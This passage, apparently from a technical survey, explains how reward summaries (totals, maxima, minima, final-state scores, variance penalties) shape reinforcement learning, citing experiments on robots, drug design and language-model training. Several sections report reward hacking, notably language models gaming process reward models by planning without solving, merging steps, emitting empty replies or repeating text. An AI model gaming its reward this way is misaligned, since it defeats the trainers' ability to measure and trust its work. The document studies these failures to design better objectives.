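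A designer can instead let runs end early and give the ended state an explicit value. In the dawdling example, a reward of 1 for each unused step gives finishing at step 5 a score of 5 + 10 + 45 = 60, the same as finishing at step 50. A slightly larger reward favours finishing early. In the quitting example, a penalty of 6 for giving up is enough to make finishing the 15-step task better than quitting. But if the task turns out to need 17 steps, finishing scores −7 and quitting is again the better choice. A much larger penalty would cover this case, but it would also keep the system working on tasks it cannot complete. The right value depends on how long tasks take, which the designer may not know.

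#### Time limits

Many training programs stop a run after a set number of steps, and the learner can treat this cutoff as a real ending. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish limits that belong to the task from limits that exist only to give the learner more varied experience. They add the remaining time to the learner's input in the first case, and change how the learner treats the last step in the second.

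In *bootstrapping*, a learner estimates the value of a state as the next reward plus γ times its own estimate for the following state. When the environment ends the run, the learner drops the second term because no more rewards can follow. Pardo and colleagues keep the term when only a time limit stopped the run, because dropping it would count the rewards that would have followed as 0.

One experiment compared three learners on a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move, no penalty for standing still, and runs of three steps. A standard learner always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in three steps. A learner that could see the remaining time stood still in those cases. A learner that bootstrapped at the time limit headed for the most rewarding goal, which is correct if the limit won't apply later.

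A system that can't tell how much time is left may be unable to learn the best policy. In another of their examples, the system can wait, which earns nothing, or jump, which earns 1 but loses 1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to jump on the last step, but a system that can't tell which step is last does best by never jumping.

The same differences appeared in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the clock visible and a limit of 300 steps, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This gained distance but would have led to a fall if the run had continued. With bootstrapping at the limit, a robot trained on runs of only 200 steps kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. A learner without a visible clock or discounting stood still and collected the bonus that Hopper gives for each step without a fall, so the incentive to dawdle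 affects trained systems too.

Each treatment has a drawback. A policy that takes the time as an input may fail in runs longer than those it was trained on. Bootstrapping at the time limit works only if the learner's value estimates are reliable for the states where runs are cut off. Short runs from one starting point may never reach much of the environment, so Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

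#### Imitation learning

In imitation learning, a system learns from an expert's demonstrations, often without a written reward. One family of methods trains a second program, the *discriminator*, to estimate the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the learner's reward rises with D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual formulas for this reward favour long or short runs, whatever the expert did. States after a run ends count as 0. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it favours staying in the run, while log D is never positive, so it favours ending the run early.

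Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could go from state 1 to state 2 and back, then follow the expert's path. Under the positive formula, Kostrikov and colleagues give the move from state 1 to state 2 a reward of about 0.3, the move to the goal about 0.477, and the move back, which the expert never makes, about 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path scores about 0.77 and the path with the detour about 1.06. The direct path would score higher only if the move from state 1 to state 2 earned less than about 0.01.

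They then fixed the discriminator at D = 0.5 for every step, so it contained no information about the expert. On Hopper, the learner still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward was enough to teach it not to fall. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a system has learned from its demonstrations.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but it doesn't solve the problem. Early in training the discriminator easily recognises the learner's steps, so most rewards are negative and the learner tends to end its runs early.

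Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to mark ended states as a separate kind of state and let the discriminator learn a reward for them too. If the expert's runs end at the goal, reaching an ended state can then earn a positive reward. They tested this on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. With the positive formula and no reward for ended states, the learner failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while their method learned quickly. The drawback is that their method has one more quantity to learn. They also tried calculating the value of the endless ended state directly, by adding γ/(1 − γ) times its reward to the last step's reward, but found this much less stable.

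### Averaging the training loss of language models

In language-model training, length also matters through the *training loss*, the quantity that the training program lowers when it adjusts the model. Even when a correct answer earns a reward of 1 whatever its length, the loss can give long and short answers different amounts of influence over each adjustment. *SeekJudge*, by contrast, changes the reward itself by averaging step scores.

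GRPO, a widely used training method, has the model write a group of answers to each question. To get each answer's *advantage*, it subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage is positive for better-than-average answers and negative for worse ones. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, and the program then has to average over tokens and answers.

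*Token averaging* gives every token in the group the same weight. *Sequence averaging*, the original choice in GRPO, averages within each answer first, so every answer has the same weight. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, propose a third rule. They average over tokens separately within the correct answers and within the wrong ones, and then weight the two results by the number of answers in each set. For a group of two correct and two wrong answers, the weights in the loss might be:

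| Answer | Tokens | Token averaging | Sequence averaging | Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 100 | 6.25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Correct | 300 | 18.75% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Wrong | 400 | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Wrong | 800 | 50% | 25% | 33.3% |

With token averaging, the wrong answers have three quarters of the weight because they are longer. Sequence averaging gives the correct and wrong answers half each, but a token in the 800-token answer counts an eighth as much as a token in the 100-token answer. The balanced rule also gives each group half the weight, but counts all tokens within a group equally.

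*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains how sequence averaging can change the length of answers. Among correct answers, the tokens of short ones are encouraged most, so the model drifts towards shorter answers, while among wrong answers the tokens of short ones are discouraged most, so it drifts towards longer ones. A model that is mostly right would therefore write less over time, and one that is mostly wrong would write more. The paper considers the effect small in GRPO, where the two tendencies roughly balance in each update, and larger in GSPO, a related method that handles each answer as a whole. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes two runs that differ only in the line of code for averaging, where one model gradually becomes concise and the other learns to ramble.

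Huang and colleagues compared the three averaging rules on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, and two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k with about 17,000 problems and Polaris with about 53,000. They trained for 500 steps with 16 answers per question and kept everything else the same. They then measured accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, with eight answers per question. The average accuracy at the end of training, in per cent, was:

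| Model and training set | Token averaging | Sequence averaging | Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 33.64 | 34.46 | 34.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 43.60 | 44.81 | 46.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 32.92 | 31.72 | 33.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 43.49 | 46.14 | 46.40 |

The balanced rule came first in three of the four cases, but two of those wins were by less than 0.3 points, and the table gives no margin of error. It had the highest peak accuracy during training in two cases. The clearest result is that token averaging was unstable. With token averaging, Qwen3-1.7B peaked at 48.42% on Polaris and ended almost five points lower.

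Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging, which gives every token equal weight, suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while sequence averaging, which gives every answer equal weight, suits Qwen3-1.7B. Six of the eight comparisons of peak and final accuracy fit this conclusion. They explain the difference by answer length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers vary more in length, which makes sequence averaging harmful. Qwen3-1.7B's answers vary less overall, but the gap in length between its correct and wrong answers is larger, which makes token averaging harmful.

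They also tracked the training loss of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It stayed close to zero under the sequence and balanced rules but drifted far above zero under token averaging, because the wrong answers were longer and dominated the average. Token averaging still reached higher peak accuracy than sequence averaging on this model with both training sets, so a drifting loss doesn't by itself show that the model is getting worse.

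## Scoring by the best moment, the worst moment or the final state

Totals and means use every reward in a run, but some summaries use only one. The *maximum* is the largest reward, and the *minimum* is the smallest. *Final-state scoring* counts only the reward of the last state. The *k-th largest* reward ranges from the maximum, when k is 1, to the minimum, when k equals the number of steps. Record D from the first worked case (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9) has a maximum of 9, a third-largest reward of 7 and a minimum of 1.

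### Computing them one step at a time

Dynamic programming needs a rule that combines the next reward with a summary of everything after it. Let r be the next reward, and let M and m be the maximum and minimum of the rest of the run. The rules, which Tang and colleagues list along with many others, are:

- maximum: max(r, M), or max(r, γM) with discounting;
- minimum: min(r, m), or min(r, γm) with discounting.

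To score a run by its k-th largest reward, the program keeps a list of the k largest rewards so far. If a new reward is larger than the smallest entry, it replaces that entry. The smallest entry at the end of the run is the score. The list starts with k entries of minus infinity, so a run with fewer than k steps scores minus infinity. Final-state scoring has the simplest rule, because it ignores every reward until only one state is left.

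Discounting a maximum favours early peaks. At γ = 0.9, the 9 at the end of record D counts as only 4.3, so D ranks below record A, which earns 5 at every step. Discounting a minimum makes positive rewards look worse the later they come. Record A scores 2.4, the discounted value of its last 5, while a record of only three steps at 5 would score 4.05. If the rewards are negative, a late disaster counts for less than an early one. A designer who wants every step to meet the same standard should therefore leave the minimum undiscounted.

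Learning the maximum without discounting has a weaker guarantee of convergence. Suppose two states lead to each other, each earns 1, and the learner's first guess is that both are worth 100. The undiscounted rule keeps both guesses at 100 forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, they fall to 90, then 81, and eventually to 1. Gottipati and colleagues proved that their rule converges for every γ below 1.

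When rewards are random, a learner also needs some record of the past, so Veviurko and colleagues add the best reward so far, y, to the state. In their earlier example, the system chose between a policy that gives 12 or 0 at even odds and one that gives 9 or 7. If y is already collected, the first policy is worth 6 + y/2 on average, and the second is worth 8 as long as y is no more than 7. The riskier policy is therefore better once y exceeds 4. With discounting, the program divides y by γ at each step, because discounting shrinks future rewards but not those already collected.

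An agent scored by its minimum reward also needs to remember the lowest reward so far, because its best choice can depend on it. Nägele and colleagues describe a two-step task whose first reward is 1 or −1, followed by a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. If the alternative to the gamble is a certain 0, the gamble is better after a first reward of 1, with an expected minimum of 0.7 against 0. After a first reward of −1, the certain 0 is better, because it leaves the minimum at −1, while the gamble has an expected minimum of −1.1.

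Nägele and colleagues turn both extremes into ordinary totals by storing the running extreme h. After the first step, each step earns max(0, r − h) for the maximum, so the system gains only when it exceeds its previous maximum. For the minimum, each step earns min(0, r − h), so the system loses only when it sets a new low. Under the first rule, the rewards for record D are 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, which add up to its maximum of 9. Under the second, the rewards for record B are 10, −10 and then zeros.

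### Searching for one excellent result

The maximum suits a search whose owner keeps only the best result. Gottipati and colleagues mention searches for a single formula that fits some data, the best formulation of a chemical product, and the best places to store carbon dioxide underground.

Their main experiment was on drug design. The system starts with a compound from a catalogue of about 150,000 and at each step chooses a reaction and a second compound to react with it. The product gets a reward and becomes the starting point for the next step. The researchers took an existing method that maximised the discounted total and changed it to maximise the largest discounted reward. They used five different rewards: drug-likeness, fat solubility, and predicted activity against three HIV targets. The best single molecule in 400,000 training steps scored:

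| Reward | Best catalogue compound | Random search | Trained on the total | Trained on the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug-likeness | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| Fat solubility | 5.51 | 8.86 | 27.22 | 27.60 |
| HIV target RT | 7.49 | 7.65 | 7.89 | 7.97 |
| HIV target INT | 6.71 | 7.25 | 7.55 | 7.67 |
| HIV target CCR5 | 8.63 | 8.79 | 9.05 | 9.20 |

The maximum scored higher on four rewards and tied on the first, where the catalogue already contained a molecule as good as any the methods found. The gains were small. Averaged over the best 100 molecules, the two methods tied on RT at 7.81, while the maximum scored 0.35 higher on INT and 0.10 higher on CCR5. Gottipati and colleagues found that their method was sensitive to γ and needed a different value for each reward.

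A single overestimate by the scorer can determine the maximum. If a scorer wrongly gives full marks to 1% of states, a run of 100 states has about a 63% chance of containing at least one of them, which is enough for a perfect score. A model predicted the HIV scores in this experiment, but when Gottipati and colleagues counted only molecules of the kind on which such predictions are reliable, the maximum still came first on all three targets. The fat-solubility score has a different problem, because medicinal chemists usually want a value below about 5. A molecule at 27.6 has an excellent score but would probably make a poor drug.

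A maximum can also help when the task is to reach a goal. Veviurko and colleagues trained programs to steer a ball through a maze in which some cells gave rewards that grew larger nearer the goal. As these cells were spaced further apart, programs trained on the total tended to settle on worse policies, while those trained on the maximum succeeded at every spacing. They suggest this is partly because a program with a record of its best reward gains nothing by staying where it earned that reward. On two tasks in which a robot arm had to push or slide a puck to a target, the program trained on the maximum learned to do so, while the standard one failed completely.

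Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied scoring by the best moment to scientific discovery. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, they trained a language model on one open problem at a time. They wanted one great solution, so the model's average performance didn't matter. Suppose the fastest known program for some task takes 2,000 microseconds. Cutting this to 1,900 may take a breakthrough, but a reward equal to one divided by the running time would rise by only about 5%. A learner that maximises the average reward has little reason to take risks for such a small increase.

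The objective weights high rewards exponentially and approaches the maximum reward as the weighting gets stronger. This maximum is over attempts, but the search also resembles one long run because new attempts often start from earlier solutions. When choosing where to start, the program rates an earlier solution by the best result that came from it, not the average.

They used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with 50 rounds of 512 attempts, for about $500 per problem. On one programming task for graphics processors, their program took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human program. On an older type of processor, the times were 2,198 microseconds for theirs and 4,531 for the best human program. They also lowered the best known bound in a problem of Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. When they compare their results with those of a similar method, they credit the objective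 and the choice of starting points together, so it is less clear how much the objective alone helped.

A very strong weighting made training unstable at first, while a weak one gave too little signal later, when improvements became small. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore adjust the weighting's strength for each starting point. *CURIO* (2026) addresses the same kind of search and adds an exploration signal based on how badly a learned model predicts what happens next.

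As in the gold-mining grid, a system that maximises the best moment has no reason to limit damage, cost or time elsewhere in the run. In Tang and colleagues' lunar-lander tests, scoring by the maximum led the lander to use its engines aggressively. Unlike a computer search, which can discard bad candidates, a physical machine has to go through every bad state on the way to the good one.

### Avoiding any bad step

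Scoring by the minimum suits tasks in which good work elsewhere can't make up for a single failure. Examples are keeping a patient's blood pressure from falling dangerously low and writing a proof in which every line depends on the one before.

An owner can also combine an extreme with a total. Nägele and colleagues trained a simulated spacecraft to land while avoiding high speeds, which could overheat it. One version took the usual total and subtracted a penalty for the highest speed in the run. Another instead penalised the square of the speed at every step. They trained five systems at each of several penalty sizes, and the penalty on the highest speed consistently gave a better trade-off between landing well and flying slowly.

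A system scored only by its worst step gains nothing by doing better at other steps, so after one bad moment it has no reason to recover. In record B, the second step scores 0, the bottom of the scale, so no later step can change the overall score. This is a serious defect in a machine that keeps running after a mistake, because that is when its owner most needs it to behave well.

Scoring by the minimum also favours short runs, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a run of 100 steps has about a 63% chance of at least one bad step, and a run of ten has about a 10% chance. A system that can end its own run therefore has a reason to stop early, unless stopping with the work unfinished also earns a low reward.

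### Judging only the finished product

Final-state scoring is right when an owner receives a finished object and doesn't care how it was made. It is also easy to optimise, because it is an ordinary total in which every reward except the last is 0. The AI doesn't have to remember earlier rewards, and discounting only adds some pressure to finish early.

Final-state scoring ignores everything that happens on the way, as when a floor is inspected only at the end of a shift. For language models, it usually means checking the final answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that this can reinforce wrong reasoning that happens to reach a correct answer.

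Final-state scoring can also leave good intermediate results unrewarded. Gottipati and colleagues note that drug-design methods that score only the last molecule fail to optimise for excellent ones in the middle of a run. If the system can save every state and submit the best, scoring the final product is equivalent to scoring the maximum, and this problem disappears. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' program, for example, returns the best solution it has stored.

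The other drawback is slow learning, because a single score at the end of a long run gives the learner little information about which steps helped. Scoring every step gives it more to learn from, but then someone has to decide how to combine the step scores.

### Training a language model on its worst reasoning step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the sum of step scores, the lowest step score and a check of the final answer on the same mathematics problems. To score the steps, they trained a *process reward model*, a second language model that judges each step of a written solution. They trained it on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had marked each step as correct or not.

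Researchers already used such models to pick the best of many finished answers, and they usually judged an answer by its worst step. In training, however, the standard method was to add the scores. Cheng and colleagues brought training into line with selection by maximising

E[min(r₁, …, rₙ)],

where r₁ to rₙ are the scores of the n steps in an answer. Every step up to and including the worst gets the minimum as its return, since the earlier steps led to the bad one. Every step after it gets 0.

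To do this without rewriting the training program, they replaced each score rᵢ with

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / [exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)].

The fraction is a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1 across all steps. Lower scores get larger weights. As the *temperature* T approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight and keeps its score, while every other score becomes 0. The program can then add up the new scores as usual to get the minimum.

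One of their training examples shows the effect. The model had to rotate a complex number and got the wrong answer. The first three of its nine steps were planning, and the other six tried to solve the problem. Without discounting, the returns were as follows:

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | The same after the transformation, T = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
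| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Training makes steps with a positive return more likely and steps with a negative return less likely. With the plain sum, it therefore makes the planning more likely and all six solving steps less likely, including two with high scores. If this happens often enough, the model learns to plan and never solve anything. After the transformation, every step becomes less likely, with the largest drop at step 5, the first mistake. At T = 1, the transformation is still far from taking a true minimum. At T = 0.1, which Cheng and colleagues used in their experiments, the whole answer scores −0.66, close to its minimum of −0.70.

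A sum of positive scores grows with the number of steps, so a system that can change the length of a run can raise the sum by adding steps. Twenty mediocre steps at 0.3 add up to 6, while five excellent ones at 0.95 add up to 4.75. The minimum can't exceed the highest score a single step can get, however many steps the run has.

#### Results

With the sum, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. The model's average over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to around 30% by step 80. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. It needed about 30% as many steps as training on checked answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks. That comparison doesn't count the human labelling that the process reward model needed.

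A mixed version used step scores for all of the roughly 8,000 problems and checked answers for a tenth of them. The average accuracy over the five benchmarks, in per cent, was:

| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Minimum of step scores | 45.6 | 48.3 | 40.3 |
| Checked answers | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Minimum, with 10% checked answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

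Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for the minimum alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but their five scores average 48.3%, which ties it with checked answers. The mixed version averaged 53.3%, but nearly all of its gain comes from a nine-problem lead on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which it scored 82.5% and both other versions scored 60%. Over the other four benchmarks, the mixed version averages about 46% and the other two about 45%. It still came first on all three models.

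Cheng and colleagues report the best version of each model saved during training. This helps methods that later break down, as the minimum of step scores did when they used it alone. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the step scores kept rising after training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

#### Three ways of cheating the step scores

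Cheng and colleagues describe three faults. In the first, the model plans but never solves the problem, as the example above suggests. This happens when some kinds of step score much higher than others and summing the scores widens the gap. Using the minimum score instead of the sum fixes it.

In the second, the model writes its whole answer as a single step. The program split answers into steps at blank lines, so the model stopped leaving any. The cause was the *baseline*, an amount the training program subtracts to compare an answer with others for the same problem. An early version subtracted the average step score once for every step. If that average is 0.2 and an answer's minimum is 0.5, the answer ends up with 0.3 if it has one step and −0.5 if it has five. Cheng and colleagues solved this by calculating the baseline over tokens and dividing by the maximum answer length, which is the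 same for every answer.

The third fault is that the model gives an answer with no real steps, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or writes nothing. The process reward model reads an answer from left to right and scores each step using only the text so far, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if no solution follows. Taking the minimum doesn't help, because an answer with one harmless step has a high minimum. The checked answers remedied this by giving such a reply a score of 0. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a process reward model that writes out its judgement might also catch it.

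Checking answers also has limits. In another test with Qwen2.5-7B, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores. At step 361 the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker marked as correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Treating such answers as wrong hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

#### Evidence from other groups

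Averaging step scores also has faults. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the average made up 40% of the reward, models split simple operations into many tiny correct steps, which raised the proportion of correct steps. When another version divided the reward by the number of steps, they put the entire solution into one step, since one correct step out of one is a perfect score. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that training on step scores produced repetitive text, and that accuracy fell as rewards rose. To address this, the paper tied each step's reward to the final outcome.

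*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar problem in a video-editing system. Late in training, the model kept using tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. The outcome reward fell after update 30 while the step reward kept rising. Reducing the weight of the step reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. The resulting model averaged 0.568 across three types of task, against 0.559 for a model trained only on outcomes, so the step rewards added little to the final score.

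Two surveys from 2026 support the minimum but don't test it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that the minimum stops high-scoring steps from making up for wrong ones. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes it as more robust than the sum. Both claims are fair for that weakness, but the breakdown after step 270 shows that a model can still exploit a minimum.

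Gadetsky and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of the scores matters as much as the way of combining them. They trained a process reward model on the solutions in PRM800K without using the human marks, and compared it with one trained on the marks. Language models trained with the human-marked reward model were prone to quickly learning to cheat it. The reward model trained without marks held up better, though it didn't eliminate cheating. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training with it gave 4% higher accuracy than training on checked answers.

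### How much it matters that a minimum ignores every other step

Scoring by the minimum ignores most of the scores, so two answers with the same worst step count as equally good even if one is excellent otherwise. This matters less in training than it seems, because once the model improves its weakest step, another becomes the weakest. Over many answers, most kinds of step determine the score at some point.

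Softening the minimum also seems to help, since a temperature above 0 gives some weight to every low score. Cheng and colleagues compared three temperatures on Qwen2.5-7B with the mixed method. After 230 steps, average accuracy was 42.8% at T = 0.01 (nearly a strict minimum), 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at T = 1. This is only weak evidence for a soft minimum over a strict one, because most of the gap between T = 0.01 and T = 0.1 comes from about four problems on two small benchmarks.

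Errors in the scores are a bigger problem. One wrongly low score fails a whole run, and such errors are more likely in longer runs. Using the second- or third-smallest score would ignore one or two of them, but it would also ignore one or two real failures. That may be acceptable in a video with a few bad frames, but not in a proof.

The objection is most serious when mistakes can be corrected. If a model makes an error and then corrects it, its solution has the same minimum score as one in which the model leaves the error and carries on. A check of the final answer would tell the two apart. Cheng and colleagues mention going back and checking as habits that improve reasoning, but under a strict minimum a model gets no credit for them after it has made an error.

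## Rewarding steadiness within one run

An owner who wants even quality throughout needs a summary that responds to the spread of all the rewards, which a minimum ignores. For a run of T steps with mean reward m, the candidates include:

- *within-run variance*: the average of (r_t − m)²;
- *range*: the largest reward minus the smallest;
- *concave step score*: the sum of f(r_t), where f rises more and more slowly, as the square root does;
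- *distance from a target*: the average of (r_t − c)² for a chosen level c, or the average *shortfall*, max(0, c − r_t), which ignores any excess over c;
- *worst window average*: the lowest mean over any w steps in a row.

Record B, the cleaner that takes breaks, never stops for more than one step at a time. Russell and Norvig's cleaner stopped for long periods, which is closer to a record E that reorders B's rewards as 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0. Record D improves from 1 to 9.

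| Measure | A | B | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within-run variance | 0 | 25 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Range | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum of square roots | 17.9 | 12.6 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| Average shortfall below 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Worst average over 2 steps | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Worst average over 3 steps | 5 | 3.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Worst average over 4 steps | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Every measure in the table separates the mediocre cleaner, A, from the one with the long break, E. The top four also separate A from B, but they give B and E the same score because they don't depend on order. Window averages separate B from E, but a window of two or four steps contains equal numbers of B's 10s and 0s, so B looks as steady as A. That is correct for an owner who only notices the average over two steps. The window length w sets how long a bad spell must last before it matters. At w = 1 the measure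 is the minimum, and at w = T it is the mean.

Record D has a variance of 7.5 even though it only improves. An owner who dislikes sudden swings but welcomes improvement could measure the average squared change from one step to the next, which is 1.4 for D, 14.3 for E and 100 for B.

Variance and range ignore the level of the rewards. A run of nothing but 0s has a variance of 0, and so does any run that stops after one step. Designers therefore usually subtract the variance from a mean or a total, with a weight λ:

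mean − λ × variance.

Any positive λ puts A ahead of B, since their means are equal. If the second cleaner took a break only every fourth step, its mean would be 7.5 and its variance 18.75, and A would come first only if λ exceeded about 0.13. The effect of a given λ also depends on the reward scale. Rescaling the rewards from 0–10 to 0–100 multiplies the mean by 10 and the variance by 100, so λ has to be divided by 10 to keep the same ranking.

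The square-root score combines level and steadiness without a weight. Raising a reward from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. Record B scores the same as a steady 2.5 per step, so its alternation has the same effect on the score as halving its quality. The score is a total of square-rooted rewards, which makes it easy to optimise, but like any total it depends on the length of the run. It also depends on where the scale starts. If every reward were 100 higher, A would score 81.98 and B 81.95, and the preference for steadiness would almost disappear.

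The squared distance from a target combines both too, because its average over a run equals

variance + (m − c)².

### Variance pooled over many runs

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, were concerned with trading, where managers check profit and loss every day and a good annual total doesn't make up for wild swings along the way. They introduced *reward volatility*, the variance of a single step's reward, pooled over all steps and all runs:

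ν² = E[(r − J)²].

The objective is J − λν², where J is the average reward per step over the same pool. If there is a discount factor γ, later steps count for less in this average.

Pooling mixes variation between runs with variation within a run. Under the earlier Coin policy, one toss per run makes the rewards all 10s or all 0s, so they vary only between runs. Under the Alternating policy, rewards switch between 10 and 0 in every run, so they vary only within a run. Both policies have a volatility of 25, because J is 5 and every reward is 5 away from it.

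The formula for distance from a target shows how the two kinds combine. Take J as the target. In each run, the average squared distance from J is the within-run variance plus (m − J)². Averaging over runs of equal length, without discounting, gives

volatility = expected within-run variance + variance of the run means.

This is 0 + 25 for P and 25 + 0 for Q. The owner therefore can't tell from a volatility of 25 alone whether the machine is erratic or unreliable, but a designer can report the two terms separately.

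Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013), in *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes*, had already drawn this distinction for endless runs. They define three variances:

- *global variance*: how far a run's long-run average scatters from one run to another;
- *local variance*: the long-run average of the squared distance between each reward and the run's own average;
- *hybrid variance*: the same, but measured from the expected average over all runs.

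Hybrid variance corresponds to volatility. It is small exactly when the global and local variances are both small, and for an important class of policies it is their sum. Brázdil and colleagues illustrate the need for local variance with a video server that delivers 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between. The video may stutter, but every user gets an average of 2 megabits per second, so the global variance is 0. The local variance is (16 + 4 + 4)/3 = 8.

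Penalising local variance alone can make a system less reliable from run to run. In another of their examples, a system repeatedly chooses between two routines, and lower costs are better. Routine a costs 0 and then 2, while routine b costs 2 both times. Always choosing routine a gives an average cost of 1 and a local variance of 1, while always choosing routine b gives an average cost of 2 and a local variance of 0.

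Suppose the owner accepts an average cost of 1.5. If the system tosses a coin at every choice, the local variance is 0.75 in every run. If it tosses the coin once and keeps to the result, the expected local variance falls to 0.5, because half the runs use only b and have no local variance. But half the runs now average a cost of 1 per step and the other half 2, which adds a global variance of 0.25. The hybrid variance is 0.75 in both cases, so the single toss only moves some of the variance from within runs to between them.

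#### What volatility implies about the return

Bisi and colleagues prove that volatility limits the return variance, which is the spread of the return from one run to another:

return variance ≤ ν² / (1 − γ)².

If P's runs continue forever, its return is either 0 or 10/(1 − γ), so its return variance is 25/(1 − γ)², exactly the limit. For most policies the limit is loose, because it allows for the worst case, in which good steps always come with other good steps. At γ = 0.99, the return variance of a policy with a volatility of 25 can be as high as 250,000, but it would be about 1,256 if the rewards at different steps were independent.

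A low return variance, however, doesn't imply low volatility. Bisi and colleagues mention a share price that moves wildly during the day and closes where it opened. They also construct a deterministic example in which repeating action a or action b gives a return of 0. Action b leads to a step with a reward of −10, which later rewards offset. The volatility is 1/γ for a and 100/γ for b, or about 1.1 and 111 at γ = 0.9, while the return variance is 0 for both.

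Adding a tiny bonus then makes b's return slightly higher than a's. A system that maximises the mean return minus a penalty on return variance now always chooses b, however small the bonus and however large the penalty. If the penalty is on volatility instead, the system can choose a, depending on λ.

### A variance penalty can reject a sure gain

Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean reward penalises rewards above the mean as well as those below it. Suppose one policy alternates between rewards of 4 and 10, with a mean of 7 and a variance of 9, and another alternates between 4 and 8, with a mean of 6 and a variance of 4. The first scores 7 − 9λ and the second 6 − 4λ, so the second scores higher once λ exceeds 0.2, even though it earns 2 points less at every second step and the same at the others.

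The numbers come from *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues, 2020). In that paper's version, the system moves at random between two states, and the penalty applies to the variance of the return. This variance is 9 per step for one policy and 4 per step for the other, so the threshold is the same.

Several other measures have this defect. If the designer subtracts λ times the range from the mean, the 4-and-8 policy scores higher than the 4-and-10 policy when λ exceeds 0.5. The average squared distance from a target of 8 is 10 for the 4-and-10 policy and 8 for the 4-and-8 policy, so the lower rewards count as closer to the target. The *Sharpe ratio*, which investors use to compare portfolios, divides the mean reward by the standard deviation. It is 2.3 for 4 and 10 and 3 for 4 and 8, so it also favours the lower rewards, and it has no weight to adjust. The square-root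 score, the shortfall and the worst window average avoid the defect, because raising a reward never makes them worse.

Tang and colleagues still trained a system on the Sharpe ratio, using a portfolio of 11 American sector indices and data from 2006 to 2021. In the test years their system achieved an average ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' method and 0.29 for an older approximation. The standard deviations over five training seeds were between 0.79 and 1.22, so the advantage is uncertain. The test can't show whether the Sharpe ratio is a good goal, because all three methods optimise it.

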